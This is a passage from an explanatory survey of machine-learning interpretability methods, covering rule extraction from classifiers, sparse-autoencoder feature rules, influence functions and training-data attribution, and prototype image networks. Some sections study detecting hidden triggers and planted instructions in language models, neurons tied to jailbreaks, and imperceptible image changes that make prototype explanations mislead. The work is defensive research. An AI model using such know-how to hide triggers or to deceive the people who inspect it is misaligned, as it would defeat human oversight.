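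Word rules did worse, reproducing 50.9% of the errors. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels, the scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the errors, so reproducing errors does not establish that J-Miner learned the classifiers' error patterns. It is more likely that the signals are wrong when the classifier is wrong because both come from the same hidden states.

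High fidelity is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a spam filter lets through every message with a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of messages. J-Miner would discard a variable for that phrase because it appears too rarely. This would barely affect the fidelity score, since a variable that appears in 1% of texts can add at most one percentage point. Someone looking for a hidden trigger therefore has to write texts that might set it off, and can't rely on high fidelity on ordinary texts.

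### Whether the word describes the signal

On average, the text contained the word that surfaced in only 9.8% of cases, and for toxicity in only 1.5%. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards without these literal cases, mean fidelity barely changed (88.6%), but with the literal cases alone it fell to 63.3%. The non-literal cases are why J-Miner beats word rules, but they also make its rules hard to read. In the *Twilight* comment, "amazing" surfaced at the word "soooo", where it might stand for enthusiasm or just for emphasis. Gao and colleagues warn that a word in a rule is only a label for a signal, and that "not bad" means that "bad" did not surface.

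Rules can match a model's predictions just as well when their variables have nonsense names, so high fidelity is no evidence that a sensible name is right. The older logit lens applies W_U directly to the hidden state, without the correction J_ℓ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens's output is biased towards some tokens and unreliable in early layers. On four of the tasks, J-Miner reached 90.8% fidelity with the logit lens and 89.9% with the Jacobian lens. Yet only 24 of the 64 variables from the logit lens had complete English words as names, compared with 63 of 64 from the Jacobian lens. The rest of the logit-lens names were fragments such as "pekt" or tokens from other scripts, including Arabic and Chinese.

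In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecards. It got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts, but mean fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Extra training on the classifiers' outputs raised fidelity to 93.3% but made the variables less accurate. For the *Twilight* comment, the small model (before that extra training) left out "amazing" and added seven negative words that had never surfaced. The label was still correct, but the reasons for it were largely false. Scorecards used as explanations should therefore take their variables from the classifier itself, even though fidelity is lower.

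The deletion tests are better evidence that the rules are related to how the classifier works. For each suitable text, Gao and colleagues took the variable with the largest effect on the scorecard and deleted the words where it had surfaced. The scorecard predicts whether this should raise or lower the classifier's score. In one toxic comment, "hate" had surfaced at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words reversed the classifier's output, while deleting "won" and "best" left it unchanged.

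Across the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 60.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% after random deletions of the same number of words. The advantage was clear on every task, ranging from 6.7 percentage points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity. But the predictions still failed about four times in ten, so they are a weak guide to any single text. The test also can't show that one variable caused the change. In the toxic comment, for example, the deletion switched off three variables besides "hate".

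### Rules in place of lists of activating texts

J-Miner's variables can also come from a sparse autoencoder, and on four tasks these gave slightly higher fidelity (91.7%). A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call each direction a feature, though it is part of the model's internal state, not the input. A feature's activation is how much of that direction the state contains. Unlike the variables from the lens, these features come without names.

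Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. The result is an example-based explanation of one part of a model, and it can be plausible but wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in the model Gemma 2 whose published description was roughly "coding syntax and web development". A text about HTML written to fit this description did not activate the feature at all, while a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

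Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replace the list of texts with rules that they derive from the model's weights. They studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. It then combines information from all of them in proportion to the weights, which always add up to one. Friedman and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs, and asked which features going into a head activate a given feature u coming out. Two scores decide this:

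attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here q is a feature of the current token, k is a feature of an earlier token, d_q and d_k are their directions, and the W matrices are the head's learned weights. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k. The value score measures how much k then raises or lowers u.

When both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, which activates the feature u when one token follows another with any text in between. One first-layer feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier, and this single skip-gram explains most of what the feature does. Another feature responds to many contexts involving cars, so describing it takes a longer list of skip-grams, any one of which is enough to activate it.

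In an absence rule, a particular token prevents a feature from activating. For example, one feature normally activates at the end of a web address, on "com" after "://". If "twitter" also appears, the attention head attends to it more than to "://". Because the attention weights add up to one, this reduces the attention on "://" and suppresses the feature. In a counting rule, activation depends on how often something appears. For example, one feature tends to activate more strongly when a text repeats the word "games".

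A list of activating texts rarely reveals these two kinds of rule. The top texts for the web-address feature do not contain "twitter", but they also lack thousands of other words, and the reader cannot tell which absence matters. If every text on a list mentions games several times, the reader will probably conclude that the feature is about games, without learning that one mention may have little effect. To find out, they would need to see texts that almost activate the feature.

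Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect of such distracting tokens by inserting them into texts that activated a first-layer feature. The average activation fell further with each added copy. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of inputs that match a skip-gram also contain a distractor. Estimates of how many features have a distractor range from over a quarter in the first layer to a majority of all features with a skip-gram rule. Distractors become more common in higher layers.

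Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules by using them to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most from an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. They measured precision, as for anchors, and recall (the share of activating texts that the rules picked out). About 100 skip-grams described most features well. The combined score for precision and recall was generally lower in higher layers, where features also needed more skip-grams. Selecting skip-grams by their estimated effect on real texts, instead of by the two scores alone, gave higher recall with fewer skip-grams, but lower precision.

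The precision figures are probably too high. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the activating ones, so testing on them rarely reveals that a rule is too broad. For example, a web address containing "twitter" would expose the missing exception, but a random sample is unlikely to include one.

The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where the input features correspond to tokens. In higher layers, each condition in a rule is itself a feature that needs explaining, and the method ignores how the layers between attention heads transform that feature. A list of a hundred skip-grams may also be accurate but too long for anyone to take in.

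### Planted rules and rules tied to neurons

Nobody knows the true rules of J-Miner's classifiers or of GPT-2, so the extracted rules can't be checked against them. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, made this check possible by giving GPT and Llama models 14 different standing instructions, such as "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it", and then trying to recover them from the models' answers alone.

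His method, RuleSHAP, works only with numbers. The model rates each topic on 11 properties, such as how controversial, common or technical it is, and other programs measure its answers for length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity. RuleSHAP then grows small decision trees that link the properties to these measurements and turns their branches into rules. It favours the properties that matter most according to SHAP, a popular method for feature attribution. On average it ranked the planted rule first in 57% of tests, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an older method without the SHAP step. RuleSHAP's top candidate was therefore often wrong, even when a simple rule was known to exist. Recovery became worse as the planted rules grew more complex, and Sovrano notes that many real behaviours are more complex still.

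*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) ties rules to individual neurons, meaning single numbers that a layer adds to the hidden state. For arithmetic, it starts with rules that separate the sums a model gets right from those it gets wrong, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". These rules guide a search for neurons that affect the model's answers. The search replaces a group of neurons with their average values, and if many answers change, it splits the group in half and repeats the test on each half. For each neuron found, RuleSHAP looks for a rule that predicts which answers will change when that neuron is disabled.

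In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, the search found 1,749 such neurons for arithmetic and for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful answers). The rule predicted the changes well on new prompts for 399 of them, fewer than a quarter. That number fell to 124 when Sovrano and colleagues started the search from rules fitted to shuffled labels. But it was 342 when the search grouped prompts by the model's hidden states and used no starting rule, so good starting rules helped only a little.

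Where it was feasible to test every candidate neuron separately, the group search had found 66% of the neurons that mattered and 97% of the most influential ones, using about 2% as much compute. This evidence is stronger than a match between outputs, because each rule predicts the result of an intervention on the model. But it shows only that a neuron is necessary for certain answers, not that it is sufficient to produce them.

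## Choosing training examples that explain a prediction

Ben's case can explain Ana's approval because it is similar to hers or because it influenced the model, and these two claims need different evidence. Similarity is a claim about the finished model, so anyone who can run that model can check it. Testing influence means comparing the finished model with the one that training would have produced without Ben's case, which nobody has built.

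### Similar cases and what they leave open

In a table with three yes/no features, one can measure similarity by counting the features on which two applicants differ. This doesn't work for photographs, because two pictures of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. Researchers instead compare the lists of numbers that a network computes from the pictures just before its output, which tend to be similar for inputs that the network treats alike. They run every training case through the network, store the lists, and look up those closest to the list for the new input. The closest case is the nearest neighbour, and the closest case with a different prediction can serve as a contrastive example.

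Three applicants each differ from Ana in exactly one feature. The last column of the table shows the decision each would get under a false rule, "approve whenever debt is low".

| Applicant | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Model | False rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| Carla | yes | no | no | decline | decline |
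| Dan | no | yes | no | decline | approve |

Suppose Ana sees one approved neighbour, Ben, and one declined neighbour, Carla. Both cases are accurate, but they fit the false rule as well as the true one, and the false rule gives the wrong prediction for three of the eight possible combinations of features. There are 32 different policies that would give Ana, Ben and Carla these predictions, because each of the other five combinations could be approved or declined.

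Dan's case rules out the false rule, but he is as close to Ana as Carla is, so a method that returns a single contrastive example could pick either. If Ana sees all three cases, she can work out the rule that Anchors produced for her. Ben's case shows that a guarantor makes no difference to someone with a steady income and low debt, while Carla's and Dan's cases show that neither condition is enough alone. She still wouldn't learn that a guarantor can make up for high debt, because the applicant whose case would show this differs from her in two features.

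It helps to show one contrastive example for each feature that matters. Real data seldom contain pairs that differ in only one feature, and the nearest declined applicant will usually differ from Ana in several. One can always edit a single feature and run the model again, but the resulting case is invented.

### Estimating the effect of leaving a case out

The direct way to measure Ben's influence is to delete his case, retrain the model and see how its output for Ana changes. Doing this for every training case would take one training run per case. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate all these effects from a single trained model, using a technique statisticians had developed for much smaller models.

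The derivation starts with the loss L(z, θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits a case z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R, the average loss over all n training cases. Now give one case z a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters shift by some small amount Δ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new parameters must satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

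Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each parameter. The slope of R was zero at θ̂, so near that point it is approximately HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is a matrix that describes how sharply R curves in each direction. Replacing ∇R with HΔ, and ignoring terms that are tiny when ε is small, gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each training case has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the slope of the loss on Ana's case gives the influence of z on her prediction:

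change in Ana's loss without z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(Ana, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, Ana's loss would rise without z, so z helped the model reach its prediction. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) explain that removing an example with a positive score should make the model less confident in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should make it more confident.

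We can check the approximation on a model that is a single number, the average of ten applicants' incomes, with half the squared error as the loss. The average is 5 and one applicant's income is 14. The gradient for that applicant is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 1, so removing the applicant should change the average by about −9/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, since the other nine incomes average 4. With a thousand applicants, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

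The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, that the loss is smooth, and that it has a single lowest point, like a bowl. Neural networks violate the last assumption and often the first. Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits that met the assumptions. For a small neural network that did not, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained this network from its existing parameters, so the test didn't show what would happen if training started afresh. For language models, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) takes a more cautious view, treating influence as the model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, and not as a direct forecast of retraining without it.

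Influential training examples do not always look like the case they explain. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, a picture of a dog was among the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish. In another, a training image of a seven made the model less confident that another seven was a seven.

Influence is especially useful for tracing mistakes. Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children. Its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for a child whom the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most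 influential patient.

### When the same outliers explain everything

In the income example, the applicant with an income of 14 is the most influential case for every prediction the model makes. Classifiers have the same problem. With the usual loss, the gradient for a training case contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the case's own label. This factor is 0.01 for a typical case with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a mislabelled or very odd case with p = 0.1, so the odd case has 90 times the influence, other things being equal.

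Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often the same training images are chosen to explain different predictions by a network that classifies small photographs. They found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images appeared among these 50,000 selections, and the network gave their labels an average probability of just 0.511. A user who asks about several unrelated photographs may therefore see the same ambiguous image each time.

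RelatIF, the method they propose, divides each influence score by the size of the shift that the training case causes in the model's parameters:

relative influence = influence / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖

A training example that shifts the whole model a lot now ranks highly only if it has a correspondingly large effect on this prediction. With this correction, 26,430 different images appeared, with an average probability of 0.928.

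It is easy to check whether the same few outliers keep appearing as explanations. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) explain many inputs and count how often each training example appears in the explanations. They also measure how many distinct examples appear (the active domain, rescaled to between 0 and 1) and how much two randomly chosen explanations overlap. Plotting each example's count against its loss shows whether the most frequent examples are outliers. A few hundred explanations should be enough to notice a handful of examples that recur.

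Removing outliers has a drawback, though. Nematov and colleagues changed the labels of some text messages by simple rules, such as "all French messages are spam", and confirmed that the model had learned the rules. They then explained predictions that a rule applied to and counted how many of the training examples in each explanation fell under the same rule. The table shows their results for explanations with five examples. The first three measures come from a task with pictures of dogs and fish, and the last from the text messages. The Datamodels method estimates influence by training many models on random parts of the data.

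| Method | Similarity to the input | Active domain | Overlap | Examples that fall under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 80% |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 75% |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 30% |

RelatIF gave examples that were more varied and looked more like the input, but it mostly missed the examples that showed the odd rule, because messages that followed or broke the rule had high losses and the correction ranked them lower. Nematov and colleagues conclude that outliers belong in an explanation when the input is ambiguous in the same way. Outliers are also useful to a developer looking for errors in the data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of a set of emails and found that using influence scores to choose which emails to inspect first uncovered the wrong labels faster than starting with the emails with the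 highest loss.

### Checking influence against retrained models

The standard test of influence scores is the linear datamodeling score. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, computed it as follows. They drew 100 random subsets of the training data, trained five models on each subset, and averaged the five models' outputs for the case of interest. They then predicted the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averages:

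score = rank correlation of [ sum of the influence scores in Sⱼ ] with [ average output after training on Sⱼ ], for j = 1 to 100

A score of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means they do no better than guessing. The test requires training 500 models, but they can be reused for any number of cases.

Adding up scores assumes that each example has a separate effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of training data in which this assumption fails. The model produces a certain output only if its training includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group from the full data changes nothing, so each group would have an influence of zero, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together would eliminate the output. Giving all four groups the same positive score doesn't help,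 because every pair of groups would then have the same sum, but only some pairs produce the output. Large datasets contain many near-copies of the same information, so an example with no individual influence may still belong to a group that the prediction depends on.

Randomness in training also lowers the score. Two models trained on the same subset differ because they start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the effect:

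measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a common image task, the typical λ was 3.43. At that value, influence scores with a true correlation of 0.60 would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46 with five models per subset, and only 0.29 with one. For two language tasks, λ was much smaller, at 0.19 and 0.39. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they are based on the same number of models per subset. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate λ from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. With this correction, they could reproduce the usual five-model score with 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

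### Influence in language models

The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, so most methods approximate it. EK-FAC breaks it into simpler pieces, while TRAK treats the model as linear and compresses the gradients. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) concludes that the linear approximation adds substantial error, but that TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, which may be all an explanation needs. Compressing the gradients too much can make TRAK lose this ability. These formal results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, but large neural networks often have more.

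*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating the Hessian. The method works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. It also fixes all the random choices in training, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning examples at a time. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison slightly disadvantages the older methods, which try to predict the average over many training runs rather than the result of one. MAGIC's predictions become less accurate when more of the data is removed, because it extrapolates from a tiny change.

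Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. This is practical for a few disputed decisions by a small model, but not for thousands of predictions. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by running the backward calculation on weighted mixtures of predictions and then estimating the influences on each prediction. For 500 predictions by a small language model, 50 backward passes gave a score of 0.39 and 100 gave 0.55, while a separate pass for each prediction gave 0.995. In both sets of language-model experiments, the methods traced outputs only to fine-tuning data, not to the much larger body of text used in the original training.

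A high score on random subsets doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked examples are the right ones to show. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. They then measured the share of those documents that each method ranked at the top. TRAK's share was about 90% when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's share almost to zero.

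Yu and colleagues traced the failures to how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens in it state the fact, and averaging over all the tokens leaves those few with little effect on the score. The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, also contains the factor 1 − p. A model that has learned a fact well predicts the important token with a probability close to 1, so that token's gradient almost vanishes. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test, a simple method that compares gradients directly found 1% of the right documents with neither change, 30% with only the top tokens, 35% with only the new loss, and 100% with both.

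They also tested the new loss on a separate set of facts by removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model. Its accuracy on those facts dropped by 8% when TRAK used the old loss and by 40% when it used the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. A drop in accuracy after retraining is better evidence of influence than finding the documents that state a fact. BM25, a search formula that only looks for shared words and favours rare ones, also did well at finding the documents with the invented facts, because those facts contained distinctive names.

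Different methods often choose different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods ranked training documents by gradients, by the model's internal states, by a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or by shared words. Rankings from different groups had little in common, and this varied little between models. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were in the same group.

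When Schoenegger and Roth read the top examples, they found that BM25 often matched documents because of repeated instructions in the prompts. Methods based on gradients, internal states or meaning sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics were unrelated. The comparison doesn't establish which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone who wants to blame or credit a particular document could try several methods until one supports their claim. Anyone who presents an example should therefore name the method that chose it and say whether the claim is about similarity or influence.

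Sometimes the question is about a general tendency, such as why a model gives harmful advice, but measuring influence on a single answer tends to favour training texts with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measure influence on a direction in the model's internal states that represents a trait such as "evil". They removed the highest-ranked examples from four datasets that were half harmful and retrained the model, which reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A much faster method, which measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was about as effective in many of the tests. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. A measure of similarity can therefore be good evidence of influence, though confirming that influence requires retraining.

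### Letting the examples make the prediction

The link between examples and prediction is certain if the examples themselves decide the prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a neural network as usual and then replace its final step with a simpler model, the wrapper box. The network still turns each text into a list of numbers, which the wrapper box uses to choose the class. The simplest version is a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the closest training examples vote. Another sorts the training examples with a decision tree, and those on the same branch as the new input vote. A third groups the training examples into a few clusters and returns the label of the closest cluster.

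Su and colleagues tested these versions with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with the original network and, for the best of the three language models, how many training examples one typically had to remove to reverse a prediction.

| Wrapper box | Accuracy change, toxicity | Accuracy change, sentence pairs | Examples to remove, toxicity | Examples to remove, sentence pairs |
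| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0% to +1.0% | −0.8% to +0.1% | 211 | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | −0.2% to +0.3% | −0.9% to +0.2% | 24 | 89 |
| Clusters | −1.0% to −0.2% | −2.8% to −0.1% | 6,377 | 140,523 |

The loss of accuracy is small, but with one language model the decision tree's recall, the share of toxic statements it caught, fell by almost 12%. This more serious drop has little effect on accuracy because only a quarter of the statements were toxic. Someone who wants to use a wrapper box as a content filter should check recall as well.

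The number of examples is a bigger problem for the reader. Removing a few neighbours usually doesn't change the prediction, because the next-closest cases have the same label and take their place. The decision tree needed far fewer removals for toxicity, though slightly more for sentence pairs. However, Su and colleagues found a set of examples whose removal changed the tree's prediction for only 12% of the toxicity inputs and 3% of the sentence pairs. With nearest neighbours or clusters, they found such a set for every input. Two earlier methods, which estimate the effect of removals for a linear classifier, succeeded for about 27% of the toxicity inputs and fewer than 1% of the sentence pairs.

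A wrapper box can show every training example that voted on a prediction, which is completely faithful but may overwhelm the reader. Showing only some of them leaves out part of the reason for the prediction. Letting fewer examples vote keeps the explanation short and faithful but may make the predictions worse.

The explanation also applies only to the wrapper box. If the original network stays in use, its predictions may differ, and the neighbours' votes do not explain them. Even within the wrapper box, the votes don't show why the network put certain cases close together, which it learned to do from the same training data. Su and colleagues kept the network's internal numbers fixed when they removed examples, so the removals show which votes decided the prediction, but not what the network would have learned without those cases.

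Clusters come closest to a short explanation, because two or three cluster centres are enough to make every prediction. Each centre works like a rough prototype, but it is an average of many lists of numbers, not an actual case that can be shown to the reader. The reader has to look at members of the cluster instead, and a few members may not represent the thousands that determined its label.

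## Building and checking a classifier that compares inputs with prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced an image classifier whose prototypes can all be viewed as images, unlike the cluster centres of a wrapper box. In this prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), each prototype is a patch of one training image, such as the head of a particular woodpecker. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these patches and adds up the similarities to choose a class.

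### From image patches to class scores

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to distinguish 200 species of birds. Like many image classifiers, it begins with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture. The network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, that describes roughly that part of the picture. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a vector of the same length.

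ProtoPNet computes the squared distance, d², between a prototype and each of the 49 vectors, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 4.6 when d² is 0.01, and 0.7 when d² is 1. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype of a head can match a head anywhere in the picture. It then calculates a weighted sum of these similarities for each species and predicts the species with the highest total.

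One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.95 to the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.45 to the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Suppose these were the only two prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other.

| Prototype | Similarity | Added to clay-coloured sparrow | Added to Brewer's sparrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
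| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | 3.95 | 3.95 | −1.98 |
| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 1.45 | −0.72 | 1.45 |
| Total | | 3.23 | −0.53 |

The network would choose the clay-coloured sparrow, with a probability of about 98%. A real total has more terms. For example, a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.50 to a head prototype and 4.39 to a wing prototype, and both counted towards the same species.

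### Tying each prototype to a training image

Training starts by adjusting the convolutional network and the prototypes together, with the weights fixed at 1 and −0.5. The loss has three parts, averaged over the training images:

loss = classification error + λ₁ × (squared distance to the nearest prototype of the same species) − λ₂ × (squared distance to the nearest prototype of another species)

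Each distance is between a prototype and the image patch closest to it, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these distances in the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when every photograph has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and no patch close to any other species' prototypes.

At this point the prototypes are vectors that do not correspond to any picture. The next step, called projection, replaces each one with the closest vector from the training images of its species. The user can then look at the part of the photograph that vector came from. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it cannot change a correct prediction that had a large enough margin. The last step refits the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero, so that the score for a species depends mostly on how closely the image resembles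 that species' own prototypes.

To show where a prototype matches, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest scores.

ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76.1% and 80.2% when built on six different convolutional networks. It was more accurate than the same network without prototypes in two cases and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the other four. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but users have three times as many prototypes to look at.

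### The argument for readable models, applied to images

Rudin helped design ProtoPNet, which applies her argument for readable models to images. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports that argument with the history of the field. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few errors do little harm. In a high-stakes decision, a single false negative may be too many, so developers should always try to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, though most never do.

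Anyone who has all of ProtoPNet's similarities and weights can redo the sum and get the network's prediction every time. ProtoPNet therefore avoids Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations, that they must disagree with the model somewhere.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, lists the reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes are meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but not that the prototypes mean anything to a viewer. The similarity of 6.50 between two woodpecker heads comes from vectors that a convolutional network produced, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other. The explanation therefore shows exactly how the similarities add up, but not why two patches count as similar.

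### Similarities that people do not share

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a prototype explanation works only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. It reports cases where the network rates patches as similar but a person would not, and cases of the reverse.

Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and changed some of the pixels by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before, but the predicted species stayed the same. The researchers then tried 200 photographs with each of two networks. They could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to the wrong place in 99.5% of the photographs with one network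 and 93% with the other. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other.

These changes have to be calculated for each photograph, so they matter mostly where someone has a reason to deceive. The other experiment shows how the same problem can arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the images of 100 of the 200 species, as could happen when a dataset combines pictures from two sources. Networks trained on this data were 80% to 82% accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test images. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces of compression, but their explanations still showed patches of birds, with nothing to indicate compression.

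This problem was easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, accuracy was 75% to 77% on compressed images and 76% to 78% on the originals. Compressing a photograph still changed its similarities to the prototypes somewhat, but less than before.

Anyone with a prototype classifier can run a similar check by compressing, brightening or slightly blurring some images and seeing whether the same prototypes still rank highest. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution with prototypes in fields such as medical imaging, though they do not reject them. Most people can tell a stomach from a head, but a doctor hoping to learn something new about a disease from the network may have no way to spot a bad match.

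*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to explain what each prototype responds to by changing image properties such as colour. This is useful, but it is a post hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet's designers had hoped to avoid.

### Checking which pixels matter

Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring cells, so the vector for one cell can depend on pixels far outside that cell. The rectangle around a bird's head can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the match depends only on the pixels inside it.

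Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, test this by adding faint random noise to everything outside the rectangle and running the network again:

change in similarity = | similarity before − similarity after | / similarity before

A drop in similarity from 4 to 3, for example, is a 25% change and means the rectangle has left out pixels that matter. They also record whether the best match moves to another cell.

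Schlinge and colleagues applied the test to ProtoPNet and two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype. PIP-Net uses the network's output channels as prototypes instead of stored vectors, and its training encourages each patch to activate just one channel and to activate the same one after small changes to the image. To find the relevant pixels, they traced each similarity back through the network, which should be more accurate than enlarging the grid. The highlighted regions were still only partly right. They were most reliable for PIP-Net and least reliable for ProtoPool, while ProtoPNet's prototypes seemed to depend on larger regions than the ones shown.

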